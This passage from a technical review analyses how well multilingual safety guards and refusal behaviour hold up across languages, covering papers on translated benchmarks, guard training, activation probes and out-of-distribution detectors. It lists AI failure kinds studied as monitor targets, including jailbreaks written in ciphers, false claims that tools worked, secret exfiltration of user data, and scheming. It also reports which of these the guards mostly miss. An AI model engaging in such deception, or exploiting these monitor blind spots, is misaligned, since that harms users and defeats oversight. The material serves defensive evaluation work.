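In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to safety. They measured whether language models refuse harmful requests, not whether a classifier flags them. They used the 315 prompts in MultiJail, which were written in English and translated into nine other languages. They tested 16 models from five companies with up to four sampling settings each, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of the ten languages, and GPT-5.2 judged whether each of the 1.9 million responses was safe.

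The probability that model j gives a safe response to prompt i in language L is:

P(safe) = σ(α_i [(θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL)])

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The other terms are:

- θ_j is the model's general tendency to respond safely.
- δ_jL is the amount by which that tendency is higher or lower in language L.
- β_i is the difficulty of the prompt in English, where a hard prompt is one that models often answer unsafely.
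- γ_L is the extra difficulty of the language for all models and prompts.
- τ_iL is the extra difficulty of this prompt in this language, which is the DIF.
- α_i is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are zero. For a model with θ = 2 and a prompt with β = 0 and α = 1, the probability of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If δ = −0.3 and γ = 0.2 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this prompt also has τ = 2 in Swahili, it falls to σ(−0.5), or 38%. Comparing average refusal rates would combine all three effects.

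Many combinations of γ and τ could fit the same data, because a higher γ can offset lower values of τ. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty varied little between languages as anchors and kept τ close to zero for them. In simulations, this worked well when about as many prompts became harder as became easier. When half the prompts became harder and none became easier, 60% of the chosen anchors were biased, which is worse than choosing at random.

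English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 from Grok, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Across the Grok configurations, 22.0% of English responses and 12.3% of Bengali responses were unsafe. Failure to understand the prompts doesn't explain this difference, since only 2.2% of the audited Grok responses showed signs of it. However, some of the 22 configurations share a model. When the researchers used one configuration per model, English was the least safe language for 6 of 16 models.

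Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, but a few bad translations had a large effect. The highest τ in Bengali was for a request for instructions to hot-wire a car, mistranslated as a question about warming one up. A helpful answer to that question isn't a safety failure, so a high τ can indicate a faulty test item rather than a weakness in the model.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the formula could predict responses in a language left out of the fitting. The AUC was 0.875, while baselines that relied on refusal rates in the missing language fell to 0.5. However, the AUC was the same without τ, which nobody can estimate for a language without data. The predictions were based on which models are safer and which prompts are harder in general, so the result doesn't show that the method can predict a failure specific to the new language. The comparison also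 lacks a baseline that combines each model's and each prompt's average in the other languages, which might have done nearly as well.

To apply the formula to harm classifiers, a developer would replace the models with detectors and "safe response" with "flagged". θ would then measure how readily a detector flags harmful texts, and a large τ would mark a text that detectors tend to miss in one language. Three changes would be necessary:

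- The test needs harmless texts, analysed separately, because a detector that flags everything would have the highest θ.
- Every detector needs a comparable threshold, since lowering the threshold also raises θ.
- The developer needs results from many detectors, because a single one can't show whether a miss is due to the detector or the text.

The formula can't be applied to a harm with no English version, because τ is undefined without an English β for comparison.

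### Who labels the test cases

Every figure so far depends on correct labels. Language models often provide these labels because human annotators are expensive, but the models may be least reliable in the languages where a detector most needs testing. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reviews one study that compared GPT-4o with human annotators using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Agreement was 0.42 on whether a text assumed someone's gender, 0.14 on gender mistakes and 0.03 on quality, and it was even lower in some low-resource languages.

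Zhang and colleagues had better results with refusals, which are easier to recognise. Two of the researchers checked 30 responses per language, and their average agreement with GPT-5.2 was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese and 1.00 in Swahili. The Swahili figure is less reliable because the checkers read those responses through Google Translate. When Claude and Gemini also acted as judges, the three models agreed least in Javanese. They also disagreed more often on the 100 prompts with the largest language-specific effects than on the rest.

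Small labelling errors matter much more when the harm is rare. Suppose 30 of 10,000 texts are harmful, and a judge finds 24 of them but also labels 1% of the harmless texts harmful. About 100 of the 124 texts labelled harmful are actually harmless. Measured against these labels, a detector with a true recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% would appear to have a recall of about 16%, if its errors were unrelated to the judge's.

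Errors shared by the detector and the judge can instead make recall look too high. If the two are built on similar models, both may miss the same six texts because neither associates a local expression with harm. The detector catches the other 24, so its recall appears perfect. A second language model may not fix this, so people who know the domain should label all the texts that the judge marks as harmful and a random sample of those it marks as harmless.

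Translating a test set avoids relabelling, because each text keeps its English label. *AprielGuard* (2025) tested its guard model this way, machine-translating English benchmarks into languages such as French, German and Japanese. But a translated set leaves out harms that have no English original, such as a slur coined in Hausa.

Translation also imports harms from the source culture. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to examine 30 perfectly translated prompts with extreme values of τ, and the speakers saw a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them, such as a Bengali request for someone's American Social Security number. A poor result on such a prompt is weak evidence about the harms Bengali speakers face.

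If every text in a test set has a match in each language, the set can't include harms that exist in only one. A developer therefore needs matched texts to measure the effect of language, and separate cases from local speakers to measure recall on local harms. Even 30 of these local cases would reveal a severe failure, though recall on examples written for a test may differ from recall on messages from real offenders.

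## Remedies that do not rely on invariance

None of the remedies Fomin tried on prompt-attack detectors could add information about the dataset left out of training. A developer can instead create data for the missing domain, train a classifier on a layer where a language model already represents several languages similarly, change where a probe reads the model, or flag any input that looks unlike the training data.

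### Creating data for the missing domain

In *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) adapted classifiers to new safety rules rather than new languages. They took a few examples that broke a new rule, found similar examples in the data for older rules, and trained on both, adjusting only a small set of parameters. On toxicity detection, they reported an AUC 9% to 13% higher than that of methods that lacked either the added examples or the limit on adjusted parameters. The approach needs a few real violations and older data that resemble them.

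Language models can also write the missing data. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, describe how NVIDIA, which distributes guardrail software, turned an English safety dataset into training data for eight more languages:

1. One language model separates generic examples, such as a question about robbing a house, from those tied to a culture.
2. Another rewrites the cultural examples for the target country. For India, a request for a joke about Jews becomes a request for a joke about Sardars, a term for Sikh men.
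3. Google Translate translates everything.
4. Filters remove poor translations and examples whose safety label has changed.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter guard on the resulting 386,661 samples, which included English. The rewriting step raised the guard's average F1 over eight tests from 81.7 to 82.8. About four fifths of that gain came from two tests, one of which, PolyGuardPrompts, consists largely of translated English prompts. On RTP-LX, a set of toxic prompts that people translated and annotated for culturally specific toxicity, F1 fell from 90.4 to 89.9. The rewriting may help mainly by making the training data more varied.

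The filters are a bigger problem for confined harms. After rewriting an example, the team keeps it only if a panel of four models gives it the same label as the English original. In the final version, an English guard must also give the same label to the original text and to a back-translation. These checks catch mistakes, but they also remove any example that is harmless in one culture and harmful in another. Like other translated data, the dataset lacks harms with no English counterpart. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss new, culture-specific categories.

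The guard performs nearly as well on eight languages absent from its training as on the nine it was trained on. The published averages imply an F1 of about 84.2 to 84.7 on the eight and 85.2 to 85.6 on the nine. (The ranges reflect uncertainty about which version of the guard the researchers used.) But the eight languages, which are Italian, Korean, Dutch, Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese, all have plenty of text online. Training on four languages worked nearly as well as training on twelve. The average over 17 languages was 79.1 with two training languages, 84.3 with four and 85.3 with twelve.

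### Thirteen languages to cover a hundred

In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) tested languages with much less data. Both work at Repello AI, which sells guardrails. They translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages, ran the translations through XLM-R, a multilingual language model, and averaged the model's representations for each language. They then grouped the averages into eight clusters. This method needs no trained classifiers, unlike Bokaei and colleagues' clustering for hate speech, which used transfer scores.

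Bansal and Mishra chose one or two data-rich languages from each cluster, 13 in all, including Swahili. They translated about 30,000 English safety examples into the other twelve and fine-tuned XLM-R on the examples in all 13 languages. The table gives F1 scores for the larger of their two guard models, which has 560 million parameters. The last column gives the average score across eleven languages absent from training, including Hausa, Pashto, Sinhala and Javanese.

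| Test set | English | Eleven unseen languages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 86.9 | 87.5 |
| StrongREJECT | 96.4 | 95.2 |
| RedTeam-2K | 82.8 | 84.2 |
| JBB-Behaviors | 78.1 | 73.7 |
| JBB-Judge | 88.7 | 86.6 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.2 | 81.3 |
| Average | 86.3 | 84.8 |

The first three sets contain only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100 on them. The loss of 1.5 points may therefore make the guard look better than it is. On the other three sets, which also contain harmless texts, the guard loses 2 to 4 points, which suggests that it raises more false alarms in the unseen languages. In Thai, it scored 68.6 on JBB-Behaviors, where half the prompts are harmful and a guard that flagged everything would score 66.7. The smaller guard scored 62.4.

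Choosing training languages by cluster seems to matter less than training on several languages. On six Indian languages, a guard trained on Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained on Chinese scored 82.7. On six East and Southeast Asian languages, the Chinese-trained guard beat the Hindi-trained one by only 0.8 points, while a guard trained on both languages beat the Chinese-trained one by 1.5 points.

Bansal and Mishra also compared transfer with training on the target language. On Assamese, a guard trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. On Sindhi, the Hindi guard did slightly better than the Sindhi one. They conclude that low-resource training data is unnecessary. But the Assamese and Hindi training data and the tests were all translated from English, so the experiment couldn't show what texts written by Assamese speakers would add.

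Cultural Kaleidoscope, a dataset whose labels reflect regional norms, is the closest thing to such a test. The larger guard scored an F1 of 56.8 on it and the smaller one 69.4, while the best of the other guards reached 76.6. Bansal and Mishra call this a weakness and link it to their use of machine translation. Data written for the specific place, such as Azime and colleagues' African prompts, may work better.

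### Layers where languages look alike

The method in *OMNIGUARD*, described earlier, chooses the layer with the highest "U-Score". If e_i is the representation of an English sentence and l_i that of its translation, the score is:

U-Score = average of cos(e_i, l_i) − average of cos(e_i, l_j) over all pairs with i ≠ j

Cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two representations point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The score subtracts the average similarity of unrelated sentences from that of translations because at some layers all sentences may have similar representations. If translations have an average similarity of 0.9 and unrelated sentences 0.85, the score is only 0.05. For Llama-3.3-70B, the score peaked at layer 57 of 81.

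The researchers then trained a small neural network to detect harm from that layer's activations, using 2,800 English examples and their translations into about half of 73 languages. Twenty of the 73 were ciphers, such as text with every letter shifted by a fixed number of places. Layer 57 gave an average accuracy of 73.4% on four toxicity datasets, compared with 59.1% to 68.3% for three other layers.

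The U-Score compares each sentence with its own translation and only selects a layer. Unlike domain-adversarial training, it does not force the classifier to flag equal shares of texts in two languages with different harm rates.

Averaged over 13 test sets, the paper's classifier leads AegisGuard in its stricter setting by 5.1 percentage points. The paper claims a gain of 11.57% over the strongest baseline, but that figure matches the classifier's average lead in percentage points over PolyGuard, which has a lower average than AegisGuard in the same table.

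The average is also a poor measure. One classifier in the comparison flags almost nothing and scores below 1% on nine of the sets, so those nine must contain only harmful prompts. Its scores on the other four can be used to estimate how a guard that flags everything would score.

| Guard | Nine harmful-only sets | Four mixed sets | All 13 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *OMNIGUARD* | 90.9% | 73.4% | 85.5% |
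| AegisGuard, stricter setting | 86.0% | 67.8% | 80.4% |
| PolyGuard | 73.4% | 75.3% | 74.0% |
| Flagging everything | 100% | about 53% | about 86% |

Flagging everything would match the new classifier's winning average. The classifier clearly does better than flagging everything on the mixed sets, but PolyGuard was one to three points more accurate on each of them, so part of the reported gain may come from a lower threshold for flagging. Three of the paper's seven researchers work at Microsoft, which sells a content-filtering service.

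On the seven English sets that the researchers translated, accuracy was 84.9% across all 73 languages and 81.9% across the languages left out of training. A version of PolyGuard fine-tuned on the same training languages got 75.1% on the left-out languages, but it was again slightly ahead on the two sets that contain harmless texts.

The researchers chose the layer using ordinary sentences that have translations, but a local slur may have no translation. The classifier can catch such a slur only if the underlying model represents it much like other abuse. The researchers acknowledge that the method may fail in a language the model doesn't understand.

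A few training examples can help a lot when the model understands the text but the format is new. In one study, researchers disguised harmful requests as lists, stacks and strings in Python programs. A classifier trained only on plain English was right about half the time, but adding fewer than five examples of each format raised its accuracy to nearly 100%. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless texts from online comments, so the classifier may have learned to tell the two sources apart rather than to detect harm.

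### A short instruction before the probe reads

David and Fomin, both at the security company Zenity, added a short instruction after the user's message and applied the probe to the activations at the end of the instruction. In one version, the instruction is to start the response by classifying the input as malicious or benign. The model never writes this response. The system processes the 29 extra tokens, runs the probe, then discards the tokens and answers the user as usual.

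The researchers tested several instructions of similar length to find out which part mattered. They left out one dataset at a time and ranked its malicious prompts against a shared set of harmless ones. These are the average changes in AUC, in points, over nine datasets:

| Text added after the prompt | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
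| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify, with length as the criterion | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify, with grammar as the criterion | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Meaningless labels worked about as well as real ones. David and Fomin conclude that classifying itself improves the ranking, whatever the categories. Most results in the table fit this, but classifying by length lowered the AUC on Llama, so the choice of criterion has some effect. Real labels also helped more than meaningless ones when the probe was limited to a 1% false alarm rate.

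The gains were largest on the datasets where the probe was weakest. On Llama, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised the AUC from about 81 to 91 on HarmBench but hardly changed it on datasets where it was already near 100. Averages can also hide large losses. On the same model, the instruction to read carefully raised the AUC on HarmBench but lowered it from 83 to 63 on the Mosscap password attacks.

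The instructions also helped probes that combine many tokens, such as the attention and MultiMax designs tested on Gemini. Average gains ranged from 0.4 points (MultiMax on Qwen) to 4.5 points (MultiMax on Gemma).

On Gemma, adding an instruction raised a probe's AUC from 0.74 to 0.93 when the probe was trained on attacks from some sources and tested on another. The instruction seems to make different attacks look more alike inside the model, which may be why it helps. On Llama and Qwen, the same AUC was already 0.93 or higher without the instruction.

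A developer needs no examples of the new harm to use this method, but the model has to represent that harm much like the attacks in training. The method might help with a fraud message that the model understands but the probe misses. David and Fomin tested jailbreaks, injections and harmful requests but not transfer between languages, so it isn't known whether an English instruction helps after a Swahili prompt.

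### Flagging whatever looks unfamiliar

All the methods so far detect signs of harm. An out-of-distribution detector measures only how much a text differs from the training data, so in principle it can flag a harm that nobody has thought of. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, MOOD, to test this. Feng is affiliated with Haize Labs, an AI testing company that supported the study.

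Existing guards have trained on so many kinds of harm that it is hard to find one they haven't seen. The researchers therefore trained their own guards on a restricted set of 85,164 conversations, labelled safe or unsafe, that left out seven kinds of failure:

- jailbreaks, such as a harmful request written in a cipher
- false claims that a failed or nonexistent tool worked
- hidden tool use, such as secretly emailing a user's data to an outsider
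- insecure code
- scheming, in which the model's written reasoning reveals a plan to harm the user
- extreme sycophancy
- controlling advice, which nudges users towards actions that harm them

A language model checked the training data for leaks. It usually found matches in less than 1% of conversations, but in 7.8% for controlling advice. Feng and colleagues attribute most matches to the checker's mistakes. The underlying language models' general training surely included material about jailbreaks and insecure code, so only the safety training was restricted.

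Two detectors worked best. One uses perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The researchers fine-tuned a model on safe conversations only. If p_t is the probability it gives to token t of a conversation with T tokens, the standard formula is:

perplexity = e^(−(ln p_1 + … + ln p_T)/T)

Perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 50%, and 4 if every token has a probability of 25%. A few improbable tokens barely raise the perplexity of a long text. If ten tokens in a 200-token conversation have a probability of 1% and the rest have a probability of 50%, the perplexity rises only from 2 to 2.4, much as averaging diluted the attack in the long Gemini prompts.

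The other detector uses the guard's activations at the last token. The researchers calculated the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these activations over the safe training conversations. For a new conversation with activations h, the Mahalanobis distance is:

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

Mahalanobis distance from the average safe conversation counts a difference as large if safe conversations rarely vary in that way. Suppose that, across safe conversations, one feature has a standard deviation of 1 and another, unrelated feature has one of 10. A conversation that is 5 above average on the first feature and average on the second has a distance of 5. If it is 5 above average on the second and average on the first, the distance is 0.5.

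The final score adds the detector's score to the guard's:

combined score = guard score + λ × detector score

Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that didn't reduce recall on familiar harms. They set each threshold so that 1% of familiar, harmless conversations exceeded it. The table gives recall for guards based on Gemma 2 9B.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
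| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar harms | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| False claims about tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling advice | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
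| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

The paper's abstract reports this as a rise in recall from 39% to 45%, an average that includes the familiar harms. Recall on the unseen failures alone rose by eight points from a lower base. The guard with both detectors still missed about 99% of the insecure code and of the false claims about tools.

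Two other detectors did less well. Taking the highest score from five separately trained guards didn't help, because their scores were nearly the same. Asking a model to state its own uncertainty raised average recall on the unseen failures to 34.0% with Gemma 2 9B but failed with several other models.

### A guard twenty times larger

Feng and colleagues also report that a small guard with detectors can outperform a guard 20 times larger without them. With both detectors, a guard based on Qwen2.5 1.5B had an average recall of 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32-billion-parameter guard alone. Most of the difference comes from scheming, where the small guard with detectors had a recall of 43.3% and the large one 24.8%. But the small guard already beat the large one on scheming without any detector, with a recall of 35.8%. On controlling advice, the large guard was 12 points better.

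The result doesn't hold for the other model family, Gemma. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma guard reached 34.8% with both detectors, while the 9-billion guard reached 38.8% alone and the 27-billion guard 40.4%. The evidence that detectors improve a guard of a given size is much better than the evidence that they can replace a larger guard.

More varied training data did not reliably solve the problem either. The researchers trained guards on six of the seven unseen failures and tested them on the seventh. They compared each guard with a set of six guards, each trained on a single extra failure, and counted a case as caught if any of the six caught it. With Gemma 2 9B, training on all six failures together raised recall on scheming from 58% to 82% but lowered it on jailbreaks from 69% to 61%. Recall on four of the other five failures barely changed.

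### The cost to Swahili speakers

Unfamiliar text is not necessarily harmful. To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 harmless conversations into Swahili, a language missing from the guard's training data.

| Method | Recall on unseen failures | Harmless Swahili flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guard alone | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| With stated uncertainty | 34.0% | 1.1% |
| With perplexity | 36.3% | 10.9% |
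| With Mahalanobis | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| With both | 39.2% | 97.8% |
| With Mahalanobis and 20 Swahili examples | about 38% | 7.6% |

The Mahalanobis version flagged nearly all the harmless Swahili text but only 1.8% of the insecure code. Language changes the activations far more than many harms do.

Suppose a service handles a million harmless conversations, 1% of them in Swahili, and the false-positive rate in all other languages is 1%. The system would flag 9,840 of the 10,000 Swahili conversations and 9,900 of the others. Swahili speakers would account for 1% of the traffic and about half of the false alarms, but the overall false-positive rate would be only about 2%. If the system blocked what it flagged, Swahili speakers could hardly use the service. Passing flagged conversations to a slower language model, as in the Gemini cascade, would be less harmful but would help only if that model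 handled Swahili well.

Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's data cut the rate to 7.6%. Feng and colleagues present this as an easy fix, and the formula suggests why so few examples are enough. Suppose the detector has 40,000 safe conversations, and Swahili shifts the activations by m in a direction in which those conversations hardly vary. The 20 examples add about m² × 20/40,000 to the variance in that direction. The shift then adds at most √(40,000/20), or about 45, standard deviations, however large m is. Without the examples, there was no such limit.

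But 7.6% is still almost eight times the rate for familiar conversations. Someone also has to collect and check harmless examples in every language and dialect, and the rarest languages and dialects are the most likely to be missed. Until those examples are added, the classifier will keep making more errors on their speakers' conversations.

The fix may also weaken detection. The 20 examples make Swahili in general look more familiar to the detector, including harmful Swahili. A Swahili scam that differs from harmless Swahili only by a code word might then pass the detector, and only a guard with no Swahili safety data would be left to catch it. MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so nobody has measured this. Without them, we also can't tell whether the guard's perfect record on harmless Swahili only means that it never flags Swahili.

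### What a developer must know beforehand

The remedies differ in how much a developer has to know about the language and the harmful behaviour.

| Remedy | Language | Behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A few examples of a new rule | Enough to label the examples | Yes |
| CultureGuard | Yes, to adapt and translate the data | Yes, with a counterpart in English |
| CREST | No, if XLM-R covers it | Yes, in the training languages |
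| *OMNIGUARD* | No, if the model understands it | Yes, or something the model represents similarly |
| Classification instruction | No, if the model understands it (untested) | No, if the model represents it like known attacks |
| Out-of-distribution detector | Only to prevent false alarms | No |

When Hausa speakers use a code word to call for violence, local moderators who know the word can write examples of it in harmful and harmless messages. A classifier trained on these examples learns the word directly, so none of the other remedies works as well.

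If the developer knows only that people will write in Hausa, a shared layer or a guard like CREST can detect threats and scams that resemble those in other languages, but it probably won't detect the code word.

A developer who knows neither the language nor the behaviour can use only the out-of-distribution detector. It might flag the first messages with the code word, but it would probably also flag almost everything else in Hausa. The operator would need someone who reads Hausa to find the call for violence among the flagged messages.
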